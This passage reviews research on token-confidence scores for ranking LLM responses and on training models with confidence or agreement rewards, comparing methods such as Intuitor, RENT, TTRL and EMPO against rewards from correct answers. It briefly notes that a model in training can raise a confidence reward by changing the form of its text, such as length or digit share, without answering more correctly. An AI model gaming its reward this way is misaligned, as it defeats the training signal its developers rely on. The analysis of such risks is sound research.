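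The results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. With Qwen3-8B, self-certainty had a within-question AUROC of 0.672, but negative entropy had only 0.499. With Gemma 4-E4B, all four scores were close to 0.66. With GPT-OSS-20B, none exceeded 0.53, so a high score was almost no evidence that one response to a question was better than another response to the same question. A result for one score on one model may not hold for other scores or models.

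Confidence scores only weakly separate right from wrong responses to the same question, which helps explain why choosing the most confident response does worse than voting. When Zhou and colleagues picked the response with the highest self-certainty out of 256, it was right 73.9% of the time, against 78.7% for the majority answer. But the accuracy of a vote weighted by confidence is a poor test of the score. Suppose four of five responses give the same wrong answer with a score of 1 each, and the fifth gives the right answer with a score of 2. The score ranks the right response above all the wrong ones, but the wrong answer still wins the vote by four to two.

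### Digits, word endings and the last few hundred tokens

A response's confidence score is usually an average over thousands of tokens, and much of the variation between tokens has little to do with whether the answer is right. Zhou and colleagues sorted tokens by the characters they contain. Self-certainty averaged 11.7 on word-like text, 15.3 on punctuation and formatting, 16.4 on mathematical symbols and 19.5 on digits. Word-like text scored lowest for every model, benchmark and confidence measure. Other things being equal, a response that writes out more calculations will therefore score higher than one that explains the same steps in words, even if the calculations are wrong.

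Self-certainty also varies with a token's position within a word. In two-token words, it averaged 12.2 on the first token and 18.2 on the second, probably because the first token largely determines which word the model is writing and the second only completes the spelling.

These effects are hard to correct for. Giving words, punctuation, symbols and digits equal weight raised within-question AUROC in four of the five models, but by no more than 0.023. Leaving out digits, or the later tokens of each word, had small and inconsistent effects.

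The part of the response being measured made more difference. Over the first 1,000 tokens, the logit gap had a within-question AUROC of 0.500, which is chance, but a cross-question discrimination of 0.723. Over the last 1,000 tokens, within-question AUROC was 0.626, slightly above the 0.615 for the whole response. A model's early confidence is therefore a fair guide to how hard the question is, but it does not predict whether a particular attempt will succeed. This supports Fu and colleagues over Legrand and colleagues on whether early confidence helps to identify correct answers, at least for models that write long responses.

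The signal near the end comes partly from tokens outside the final answer. Removing the answer tokens from the last 1,000 left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.628, and scoring the answer tokens alone gave 0.633.

Confidence in the answer itself can also reflect how firmly the reasoning has committed the model to that answer. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) compared Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, which leaves the model's weights unchanged, and fitted a formula that predicts correctness from six signals. For the 8-billion-parameter model, a higher log-probability on the answer tokens raised the predicted chance of a correct answer with reasoning off (coefficient +0.129) and lowered it with reasoning on (−0.176). The sign did not flip in the 32-billion-parameter model. These coefficients apply with the other five signals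 held fixed, so they don't contradict Zhou and colleagues' finding that confidence on the answer tokens, taken alone, is somewhat higher for right answers.

### TACS: one part of the response for the question, another for the answer

Zhou and colleagues turned the difference between early and late confidence into a sampling method called Target-Aligned Certainty Scaling (TACS). It works in two stages:

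1. The system samples complete responses until 32 of them have an average logit gap above a threshold over their first 1,000 tokens, or until it has 256 responses. Questions that seem hard get more samples.
2. It ranks the responses by their average logit gap over the last 500 tokens and takes a Borda vote with p = 1.

Zhou and colleagues set each model's threshold using a separate mathematics competition. Across the five models and three benchmarks, TACS reached 79.54% accuracy, compared with 78.71% for a majority vote over 256 responses, and used 17.6% as many tokens as the vote.

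Most of that saving is available without any confidence signal. A majority vote over 32 responses reached 78.27% with 12.5% of the tokens, so the other 224 responses added less than half a point. TACS scored 1.27 points higher than the 32-response vote and used about 40% more tokens.

Most of the gain came from the second stage, which weights the votes by late confidence. The first stage with a majority vote reached 78.44% accuracy, 0.17 points above the fixed sample of 32, and weighting the votes added another 1.10 points. The stronger signal, which identifies hard questions, therefore improved accuracy less, probably because extra samples on a hard question seldom change which answer is most common. Vote weighting used the weaker signal, but it could change the winner when the vote was close. It helped in four of the five models.

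Althoubi tested seven weighting methods on eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations significantly beat majority voting after correction for multiple tests. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time. Althoubi used only eight responses per question, and an effect of about one point would be hard to detect in benchmarks of 83 to 500 problems. The two results are compatible if weighting has a small benefit that grows with the number of responses.

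### Does the score depend on the reasoning?

If confidence measured the quality of an argument, it should depend on whether each step follows from the ones before. *Reasoning or Fluency?* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested this by sampling ten responses per question from three models on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and logic. Kim and Kim disrupted only the scoring, not the answers, and checked whether the most confident response was still as likely to be right.

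In one test, they scored each step without letting the model attend to the earlier steps. In a harsher version, they also hid the question. They also shuffled the steps, and had a much weaker model with 0.5 billion parameters compute the scores. The table gives the accuracy of the selected answers in per cent, averaged over the five benchmarks and three selection methods (self-certainty, log-probability and entropy).

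| Model | Intact | Earlier steps hidden | Question hidden too | Steps shuffled | Scored by small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.7 | 49.4 | 48.3 | 48.4 | 48.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 28.7 | 27.4 | 29.0 | 29.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 31.9 | 31.9 | 32.2 | 33.0 | 31.6 |

The largest drop is 1.7 points, for Llama without the question or earlier steps. In their text, Kim and Kim describe a drop of 6.9 points for Phi when they hid the earlier steps, but this appears to be a copying error, because Phi's intact results in that comparison are identical to Qwen's on four of the five benchmarks. With the intact results they give for Phi elsewhere, the average is 31.88% both with and without the earlier steps.

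Two further tests covered only Qwen on MATH-500. Paraphrasing every step with GPT-4o-mini lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, and scoring only an early part of each response made little difference. These results are less informative because Qwen's selected answers were already right about 94% of the time, which leaves few questions where the choice of response matters.

Kim and Kim conclude that the scores mainly measure local fluency, meaning how predictable each sentence is by itself. Their results rule out a strong dependence on the order of the steps. But selection accuracy can also stay the same because confidence was not helping in the first place. On GPQA, where each question has four options, a randomly chosen Phi response was right 23.9% of the time and the one selected by confidence 24.9%, so disrupting the score could hardly lower accuracy.

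Averaging the three scores also hides changes that cancel out. When the small model computed the scores, selection by self-certainty fell from 38.7% to 36.5% and selection by entropy from 37.1% to 35.7%, while selection by log-probability rose from 33.7% to 36.6%. Self-certainty therefore depends somewhat on the ability of the model that computes it.

The accuracy figures need some caution, because Llama's selected answers were right only 26.9% of the time on GSM8K. In Kang and colleagues' tests, the same model was right 82.1% of the time with a single response per question. A fault in extracting or marking the answers probably explains the gap.

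Kim and Kim also proposed a contrastive score meant to isolate the connection between steps:

contrastive score = R − α·R̂

The contrastive score is R − αR̂, where R is the ordinary confidence score, R̂ is the score with the context hidden, and α is 0.5. If two responses both have an ordinary score of 10, and hiding the context leaves the first at 10 but lowers the second to 6, their contrastive scores are 5 and 7. The second response scores higher because the context makes its steps more predictable.

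The contrastive version of self-certainty was more sensitive to disruption. Its accuracy fell by 1.0 points with shuffled steps and by 4.0 with the small scorer, compared with 0.5 and 2.2 for plain self-certainty. It was only slightly more accurate at choosing answers, at 39.1% against 38.7%. In a separate test of α values, the advantage at α = 0.5 was less than 0.1 points.

### Is it just length?

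Wrong responses tend to be longer than right ones. *U-Space* (2026) found that on four benchmarks the median wrong response was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one. Any score that falls as responses get longer will therefore look like a measure of correctness.

In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) tested this for DeepConf, which scores a response by its least confident stretch of 2,048 tokens. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B generated 16 responses to each of 200 MATH500 problems and 300 GSM8K problems. Mallappa compared responses only within the same problem and included only those that reached an answer. To remove the effect of length, Mallappa fitted a line within each problem to predict the score from the logarithm of response length, then ranked responses by how far their scores were above or below the line.

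| How responses are ranked | AUROC, MATH500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| DeepConf score | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Shortest first | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| DeepConf score with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Length alone beat DeepConf on MATH500 and tied with it on GSM8K. With length removed, DeepConf's score was no better than chance on either benchmark.

Part of the cause is that a longer response contains more windows, so there are more chances for one to have low confidence. This would hardly matter if confidence varied independently from token to token, because averaging 2,048 independent values divides their standard deviation by √2048, or about 45. But real confidence drifts slowly, and averaging over a long window doesn't remove slow drift. Mallappa checked this within individual MATH500 responses by extending the scored part from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens. The lowest window's confidence fell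 by 0.74, but by only 0.15 when Mallappa shuffled the tokens' confidence values to remove the drift.

Confidence fluctuated slightly more from one token to the next in wrong responses, and a score based on this fluctuation still had an AUROC of about 0.55 on both benchmarks after the effect of length was removed. Combining this score with length did not rank responses better than length alone.

Early stopping did not help either. On MATH500, sampling fewer responses gave 90.0% accuracy with half the tokens of the full sample, compared with 88.4% for the best rule that abandoned responses when confidence dropped. Filtering by confidence before the vote had little room to improve accuracy on this benchmark, because the majority vote was right on 92.0% of problems and at least one response was right on only 92.5%.

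These results come from one small model, and the MATH500 evidence comes from only 31 problems with both right and wrong answers. The confidence interval for the length-removed AUROC on MATH500 runs from 0.37 to 0.61, so the test could have missed a modest real signal. When a response is shorter than a single window, DeepConf's score is just the average confidence of the response, and this was true of 44% of the MATH500 responses and 75% of the GSM8K responses. Fu and colleagues designed the method for larger models that write much longer responses.

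### Length in larger models

Length is also a strong signal in larger models. In Althoubi's tests, its AUROC was 0.757 to 0.965 on open-ended mathematics problems, but only 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. It worked as well in models without reasoning training as in models with it. Some other signals worked only because they correlated with length. Counting hesitant words such as "maybe" and "wait" gave an AUROC of 0.807 for Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, but this fell to 0.474 once Althoubi removed the effect of length.

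These AUROCs appear to pool responses to different questions, so they partly reflect how difficult the questions are. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by the share of other models that failed them. The length of a model's solution had a rank correlation with difficulty of 0.49 on one set of problems and 0.57 on another, compared with 0.26 and 0.24 for average token entropy. Solutions to harder problems were longer even when the model solved them (correlations of 0.59 and 0.48), so a high pooled AUROC for length does not show that shorter answers to the same question are better.

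Zhou and colleagues tested DeepConf on larger models, with up to 32 billion parameters, using 256 responses per question. Keeping the 10% of responses with the highest average confidence across their least confident windows lowered the accuracy of the vote by 1.2 points compared with plain majority voting. Keeping the 10% with the highest average confidence at the end of the response raised accuracy by 0.6 points. This fits Mallappa's explanation, because a final window of fixed size gives a long response no extra chances to score low. But Zhou and colleagues did not compare either score with response length.

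Token confidence seems to reflect more than response length. Zhou and colleagues' within-question AUROC of 0.626 covers only the last 1,000 tokens, so it cannot result from longer responses having more windows, although long responses could still end less confidently for other reasons. *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found that a learned model given the whole sequence of confidence values chose better answers from 128 responses per question than DeepConf-style averages did, but the model may also have learned to use length. To settle this, researchers would need to repeat Mallappa's comparison that removed the effect of length, using large models, hard problems and many more questions that have both right and wrong answers.

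### What GRPO can learn from the score

The within-question result matters most for training because GRPO compares only responses to the same question. A confidence score splits into two parts:

score of response i to question q = average score for question q + deviation of response i

GRPO subtracts the group's average from each response's score, so only the deviation from that average affects the update. The cross-question signal, which is the stronger one in Zhou and colleagues' results, therefore does not affect the advantages. In their two-question example, every response would have an advantage of zero, so the model would learn nothing from the score despite its pooled AUROC of 0.9.

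By a rough calculation, the remaining signal is weak. Suppose half the responses in a large group are right, and the scores of right and wrong responses follow normal distributions with the same spread. An AUROC of 0.615, the average for self-certainty, then gives right responses an average advantage of about +0.20 and wrong ones −0.20. An AUROC of 0.532, the average for negative entropy, gives about ±0.06. A reward based on checking the answers gives +1 and −1. The confidence reward still favours right responses on average, but most of each update is unrelated to correctness. With Gemma 4-26B, the within-question AUROC of negative entropy was 0.482, so by the same calculation the reward would slightly favour wrong responses on average.

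GRPO also discards information about how far to trust a comparison, because dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the overall size of the gaps in confidence. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), which had already proposed measuring discrimination within questions, found that the larger the gap between two responses, the more likely the more confident one was to be right.

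Subtracting the group average removes the effect of question difficulty, but not the effects of length, the share of digits or the predictability of the wording, which vary between responses to the same question. DeepConf's minimum favours short responses, while Kang and colleagues found that log-probability and entropy favour long ones. A model in training can therefore increase its reward by changing the form of its text without getting more answers right.

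## Can confidence replace correct answers as a training reward?

Training on confidence scores raised accuracy in several experiments, sometimes by nearly as much as training on correct answers. This happened even though the scores only weakly favour right responses over wrong ones to the same question.

### How Intuitor works

Intuitor, Zhao and colleagues' method, needs only a set of questions. Their main runs used the 7,500 training problems from MATH and two base models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to predict text but not to follow instructions reliably. One update works as follows:

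1. The model writes seven responses to each of 128 problems. The prompt asks for reasoning first and then a final answer in a box.
2. The system computes the self-certainty of each response from the next-token distributions of the model in training.
3. GRPO normalises the scores within each group of seven and updates the weights, so that responses with above-average self-certainty become more likely and the others less likely.

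Suppose four responses to one question have self-certainties of 12.0, 12.4, 12.6 and 13.0. The mean is 12.5 and the standard deviation is 0.36, so the responses' advantages are −1.39, −0.28, +0.28 and +1.39. The calculation does not use the final answers.

A full run takes 58 updates, one pass through the problems. The scorer changes along with the model, because step 2 always uses the current weights. When Zhao and colleagues instead used a frozen copy of the original model as the scorer, accuracy eventually collapsed.

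### Intuitor against correct answers

Zhao and colleagues compared Intuitor with two versions of GRPO that had the same settings. One rewarded responses that matched the correct answer, and the other rewarded responses that matched the most common of the seven answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
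| None (base model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Correct answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, Intuitor achieved about three-quarters of the improvement that GRPO achieved with correct answers. Intuitor solved 12 fewer of the 500 problems in MATH500 than GRPO, which could be chance, and about 45 fewer of the 1,319 in GSM8K, which is less likely to be. On both benchmarks, rewarding the most common answer worked better than Intuitor's self-certainty reward and almost exactly as well as rewarding the correct answer.

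Intuitor did better on the two programming benchmarks, although none of the three training runs included code. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewarding the whole response rather than only its final answer. Their examples suggest that part of the difference is whether the model attempts the task. On one LiveCodeBench problem, the untrained model returned the placeholder comment from the prompt, "YOUR CODE HERE". It did the same after 10 and 20 updates with Intuitor, but wrote a correct program after 40. On another problem, the model trained on correct answers returned the same placeholder.

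The programming result also depends on the KL penalty. Intuitor scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench with β = 0.005, the setting in the table. It scored 9.0% with β = 0.0001 and 8.1% without the penalty, both below the base model. MATH500 accuracy varied by only two points across the same settings. Zhao and colleagues report no results for GRPO with correct answers at different penalties, so a different penalty might have improved its programming score too. Intuitor also scored 15.3% on LiveCodeBench when trained on programming problems instead of mathematics.

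### A faster start

After ten updates, Intuitor was ahead of GRPO with correct answers on both mathematics benchmarks and with both models.

| Model | Reward | GSM8K, 10 updates | GSM8K, end | MATH500, 10 updates | MATH500, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Correct answer | 8.1 | 74.7 | 29.6 | 56.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Self-certainty | 15.2 | 71.1 | 36.8 | 53.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Correct answer | 75.8 | 82.6 | 59.6 | 63.6 |
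| Qwen2.5-3B | Self-certainty | 81.1 | 79.2 | 61.8 | 61.2 |

Zhao and colleagues suggest that a continuous score computed from every token guides early learning better than a reward of one or zero. This is plausible for the smaller model, which started at 9% on MATH500. If every attempt had a 9% chance of success, 52% of groups of seven would contain no right answer, and GRPO would learn nothing from them. A confidence score would still rank the responses in those groups.

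With confidence as the reward, the larger model led early on, but it had already made nearly all of its gain. Its accuracy was slightly higher after ten updates than after 58, while GRPO with correct answers kept improving and overtook it.

That pattern suggests using confidence first and correct answers afterwards. Zhao and colleagues tried this on Qwen2.5-3B, with one pass through the problems for each reward, and reached 67.2% on MATH500. Two passes with correct answers as the reward reached 64.4%. Averaging the two advantages within a single run reached 63.2%, so it did not help.

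### Larger models and other families

The next table compares the same two rewards on other models, in per cent. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-SFT already had some training in following instructions.

| Model | MATH500: base | Correct answer | Intuitor | LiveCodeBench: base | Correct answer | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 2.6 | 20.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 67.4 | 75.8 | 77.0 | 22.0 | 29.6 | 30.0 |
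| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 43.6 | 49.4 | 47.6 | 10.6 | 12.7 | 13.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-SFT | 30.2 | 37.4 | 37.2 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 2.8 |

On the larger Qwen models, Intuitor matched or slightly beat training with correct answers in mathematics, so the gap at 3 billion parameters did not widen with size. Its lead in writing programs disappeared. The OLMo result is useful because that model's training data is public, so researchers can check whether it included the test problems.

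These runs needed different settings because, with the original ones, the 7-billion-parameter model solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one. Training made this worse, so Zhao and colleagues simplified the prompt, lowered the learning rate and sampled more responses per problem. Intuitor failed to raise the near-zero accuracy of the Llama-3.2-3B base model, probably because that model could not use the chat format. Intuitor seems to need a model that can already produce some sensible answers.

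The gains carried over unevenly to other tasks. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4.1 compares responses to general instructions, Intuitor raised Qwen2.5-14B's win rate from 8.5% to 20.6%, while rewarding correct answers raised it to 17.5%. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, Intuitor raised the scores of the 3B, 7B and 14B Qwen2.5 models by less than two points each.

### Lowering entropy through the weights

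Agarwal and colleagues, whose EM-INF method adjusts logits during sampling, also used entropy to train the model's weights. They tried two training methods, which differ in how the update uses entropy.

EM-FT uses entropy as a loss. The model writes one response to each prompt, and the system changes the weights to reduce the sum

Σₜ H(pₜ)

over the response's tokens. This applies to the weights the same pressure that EM-INF applies to the logits: at each position, the most probable token gains. There is no comparison between responses and no reward.

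EM-RL uses entropy as a score. The model writes four responses, and each one's reward is either the negative of the same entropy sum (EM-RL-token) or the log-probability of the whole response (EM-RL-sequence). The algorithm reinforces responses whose reward is higher than the average of the other three. Suppose a model starts a solution with one approach 70% of the time and another 30% of the time. EM-FT makes the first approach more likely, but EM-RL can make the second more likely if it leads to text in which the model is more certain. Both rewards also favour short responses because they are sums over tokens.

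Agarwal and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Qwen models on 35,000 mathematics prompts and 25,000 programming prompts. EM-RL builds on an algorithm called RLOO. The RLOO results in the table come from training with rewards for correct answers. The columns give average accuracy in per cent over five mathematics benchmarks and two programming benchmarks.

| Training | Uses correct answers | Mathematics | Programming |
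|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 24.9 | 22.3 |
| RLOO | yes | 43.9 | 27.5 |
| GRPO | yes | 42.1 | 25.4 |
| EM-FT | no | 40.2 | 22.8 |
| EM-RL-sequence | no | 41.6 | 26.4 |
| EM-RL-token | no | 42.9 | 27.0 |

EM-RL-token beat GRPO on both averages and came within a point of RLOO. EM-FT achieved most of the gain in mathematics with about a thirteenth of the compute, but hardly improved programming.

The results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were much weaker. RLOO with correct answers raised the model's average over the five mathematics benchmarks from 19.6% to 25.6%, while none of the three entropy methods raised it above 20.5%. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the model lacked the reasoning habits that make confidence informative. Intuitor had raised a smaller, newer Llama model's MATH500 score by four points, so the model family alone does not determine the outcome.

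Contamination could also explain Qwen's larger gains, since a model may be confident because it has seen the problems before. To rule this out, *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* trained a 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data with such problems removed. About ten updates on a single unlabelled prompt then substantially improved the model's mathematics, logic and programming.

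### RENT: the same signal with more controls

RENT, the method in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, uses negative average token entropy as the reward in GRPO. Averaging over the response's length removes the advantage that EM-RL's summed rewards give to short responses. The researchers tested RENT on six instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters.

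They also compared several other rewards using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The format reward goes to any response that puts its answer in the required form, and the random reward gives one or zero with equal probability.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6 | 76.2 | 42.3 | 11.0 | 31.1 | 50.2 |
| Random | 91.0 | 77.4 | 45.9 | 15.6 | 34.2 | 52.8 |
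| Correct format | 91.3 | 77.4 | 45.8 | 15.6 | 33.8 | 52.8 |
| Self-certainty | 92.9 | 78.3 | 52.5 | 20.0 | 33.7 | 55.5 |
| Majority answer | 93.3 | 82.2 | 52.1 | 17.2 | 34.6 | 55.9 |
| Entropy (RENT) | 91.1 | 82.3 | 51.8 | 27.0 | 36.5 | 57.7 |

The format reward alone produced about a third of RENT's gain, as did the random reward. All three confidence-based rewards beat both controls on average. RENT's lead over the majority reward comes entirely from the 30 AIME problems. Without them, both average about 65.5%.

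The researchers deliberately trained and tested on the same questions, except on GSM8K, because they were studying how a model can adapt to the questions it is given. Only the GSM8K results therefore measure performance on new questions. There, RENT improved five of the six models by 1.1 points or less. Most of these five already scored above 85%, but Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct started at 74.5% and rose only to 74.8%. The sixth model, Mistral-7B, improved from 38.1% to 49.2%.

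### RLSC: the probability of the whole response

Li, Skripkin and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Is All You Need*, started from majority voting and asked what it optimises. If a model gives response y with probability p(y), then two independent responses are identical with probability

F = Σ_y p(y)²

F is the average probability that the model assigns to its own responses, so it can serve as a measure of confidence. It reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always writes the same response. The RLSC method increases F by sampling responses and raising the log-probability of each in proportion to its probability p(y). In practice, RLSC adds a constant α, for example 0.1, to that weight to make training more stable.

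After 10 or 20 updates on AIME 2024, with 16 responses sampled per question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 51.4% to 72.6% on MATH500 and from 13.3% to 26.7% (four problems to eight) on AIME 2024 itself. Its accuracy on GPQA rose from 21.4% to 24.1%, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model's fell from 19.2% to 15.8%.

These figures are weaker evidence than Intuitor's because Li and colleagues did not compare RLSC with training on correct answers or with a format reward, and they note that the original model often failed to function properly in their tests. The constant α also makes it unclear how much confidence contributes. A 300-token response whose tokens average a probability of 0.97 has a total probability of about 0.0001, so with α = 0.1 its weight is 0.1001. A response half as probable would have almost the same weight. Unless responses are short or nearly certain, the method trains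 the model almost equally on everything it samples.

### RLSF: confidence as a source of preferences

Reinforcement learning from self-feedback (RLSF) uses confidence to train a separate reward model. Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, proceed as follows:

1. The original model takes its ten most probable first tokens for a question and completes each one greedily, which gives ten different responses.
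2. The system adds "So the answer is" to each response to identify the words that contain the final answer.
3. At each token of that answer, it computes the gap between the highest and second-highest next-token probability. The average gap is the response's confidence.
4. It ranks the ten responses by confidence and trains a reward model to prefer the more confident ones.
5. The reward model then supplies the rewards for training with PPO.

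Confidence replaces human preferences in an otherwise standard procedure. Scoring only the final answer also reduces the influence of wording and length. But the reward model is fixed once training starts, so it shares a weakness with the frozen scorer that failed in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

Van Niekerk and colleagues measured how often the reward models agreed with human preferences between pairs of mathematics responses. The one built from Gemma 2 2B agreed on 81.4% of pairs, and the one built from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model agreed on 76.1%. Guessing would give 50%, and reward models trained on human preferences reached 97%.

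Training on these rewards raised accuracy in five of six combinations of model and benchmark. The largest gain was on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, where the small model Phi-2 improved from 54.5% to 61.1%. On GSM8K, Gemma 2 improved from 85.6% to 88.1% and Qwen from 53.7% to 58.6%. Calibration error fell in four of the six combinations. Without this training, generating ten responses and returning the one with the most confident answer gave similar accuracy on GSM8K (89.2% for Gemma 2 and 58.5% for Qwen). The main benefit of training on GSM8K was speed, because the trained model needs only one response.

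### Agreement as a reward

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) rewards a model for giving its own most common answer. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) samples 64 responses to each question and takes the most common answer as the label. It then trains the model with GRPO on 32 of those responses, giving a reward of 1 to those that match the label and 0 to the rest.

*Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), which groups responses by meaning. Each response's reward is the share of all responses that fall in its group. In mathematics, simple text-matching rules can do the grouping. For free-form questions, a small language model compares the meanings, so EMPO is not limited to questions with a single short answer.

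In the earlier example, where five responses end in 12, two in 15 and one in 9, TTRL gives each 12 a reward of 1 and the other responses 0. EMPO gives each 12 a reward of 0.625, each 15 a reward of 0.25 and the 9 a reward of 0.125, so it penalises the 9 more than the 15s.

These methods belong with the confidence rewards because their reward also comes from the model's own output distribution. In the limit of many samples, EMPO's expected reward is Σ_c p(c)², where c is a meaning. This is the same formula as RLSC's objective F, with meanings in place of exact wordings. EMPO's reward can therefore reach its maximum while the model still varies how it gets to an answer, whereas RLSC's objective reaches its maximum only when the wording is also fixed.

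TTRL produced some of the largest gains of any method here. Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024 and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH500. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, which already had extensive reasoning training, rose from 51.7% to 69.2% on AIME 2024. Like RENT, TTRL trains on the test questions without their answers, but Zuo and colleagues found that training on one benchmark also improved results on the others. Repeating the vote after each update can also improve the labels. In a run on AMC problems, the majority answers and single responses both became more accurate.

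EMPO keeps training and test questions separate. In the conference version of the paper, it raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average on mathematics benchmarks from 33.7% to 51.6%, and Qwen2.5-7B's score on MMLU-Pro from 32.1% to 50.1%. Much of the second gain may come from the prompt, since Zhao and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-7B at 49.7% without EMPO training when they used the benchmark's own prompt format.

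### The case for confidence rewards

The main argument for confidence rewards is that they need no labels, but researchers still used some feedback from outside the model. Agarwal and colleagues used a validation set to decide when to stop their RL runs. When Zhao and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose briefly and then fell with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, but did not fall with 1 × 10⁻⁶. They could see this only because they had the correct answers.

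A second argument is that confidence provides feedback on every token, while a checked answer provides one bit for the whole response. This is true of EM-FT, which adjusts the distribution at each position. In Intuitor and RENT, every token contributes to the score, but GRPO then gives all of them the same advantage, so a bad step in a confident response is reinforced as much as the rest.

Zhao and colleagues also suggest that when people can no longer evaluate models' work, learning from internal signals might be the only way for the models to keep improving. The experiments do not test this directly, because they all use questions with known answers or ones that a stronger model can judge, which is how the researchers could tell that the models had improved. Yang and colleagues see a trade-off in which a reward that depends less on independent evidence is more vulnerable to miscalibration,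 correlated errors and exploitation. RENT's developers warn that overconfidence could make the method fail catastrophically, and that using it in the real world without safeguards could be dangerous.

### Which models and subjects the tests cover

Most of these experiments used models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model, Qwen2.5-32B, rose from 55.8% to 83.2% on MATH500 when trained with TTRL. This fits Zuo and colleagues' view that larger models should benefit because their majority answers are more often right. Qwen2.5-32B is still small compared with the leading models of 2026, and Zhao and colleagues leave models with hundreds of billions of parameters to future work.

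Most of the training questions and tests are in mathematics, and the gains in other subjects are usually smaller. Across six models, TTRL added between 7 and 40 points on MATH500, but its effect on GPQA ranged from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 4.9. RENT improved all six of its models on GPQA, by 2 to 17.5 points. However, five of the six had started below 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that many of their answers were missing or in the wrong form.

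*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes later work that extends the agreement rewards to questions combining images and text. It is still unclear when these rewards work. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the field has lacked a formal account of when a model's own majority answer is reliable enough to train on.

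## Why does rewarding confidence help at first?

A confidence reward carries no information about which answers are right, but accuracy rose early in most of the training runs described so far. Much of the rise seems to come from two changes. Training makes a model's most common answers even more common, which helps wherever those answers are right. It also gets more responses to end with an answer that the marking program can read. With some models, though, even random rewards raise accuracy, so a gain under a confidence reward doesn't always mean confidence was a useful guide.

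### Sharpening towards the most common answer

He and colleagues worked out what training does to a single question when the reward is 1 for the model's most common answer and 0 for any other. The objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. At its maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total, so the quantity

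r(y) − β · log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

must be the same for every response y. Solving for π gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Responses with the most common answer have r = 1, so their probability grows by a factor of e^(1/β) relative to all the others. If their total share was p, the new share is

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each step multiplies the majority answer's odds, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β), which is 7.39 when β = 0.5. If the majority share p starts at 0.60, the odds are 1.5. One step raises the odds to 11.1, a share of 0.917, and a second step raises the share to 0.988. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so the numbers are the same whether the majority is right or wrong.

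The second step uses the updated model as the new reference. The theorem by He et al. assumes this reset happens at every step, and the share then converges to 1. GRPO normally keeps the original model as its reference, so the share would stop at 0.917. This difference matters little in practice because researchers use much weaker penalties. At β = 0.005, the value in Intuitor's main runs, the odds could grow by a factor of e²⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁷, before the penalty stopped them.

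The theorem also assumes that the most common answer stays the same throughout and that every update makes some progress. He et al. checked both assumptions on four MATH500 problems, training on one problem at a time with 1,024 responses per update. At the first update, the most common answer to each problem made up 7% to 15% of the responses. After 50 updates, the same answer made up 98.5% to 99.8%. But most of these methods sample far fewer responses. With eight responses and several answers of similar frequency, the most common answer could change by chance from one update to the next.

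The argument is less complete for rewards based on token probabilities. He and colleagues sketch a proof that assumes a more probable response always gets a higher reward, but length normalisation breaks that assumption. A response of ten tokens, each with probability 0.5, has a joint probability of about 0.001. A response of a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, has a joint probability of only about 0.00003 but a higher length-normalised score. Self-certainty doesn't meet the assumption either, as He and colleagues acknowledge.

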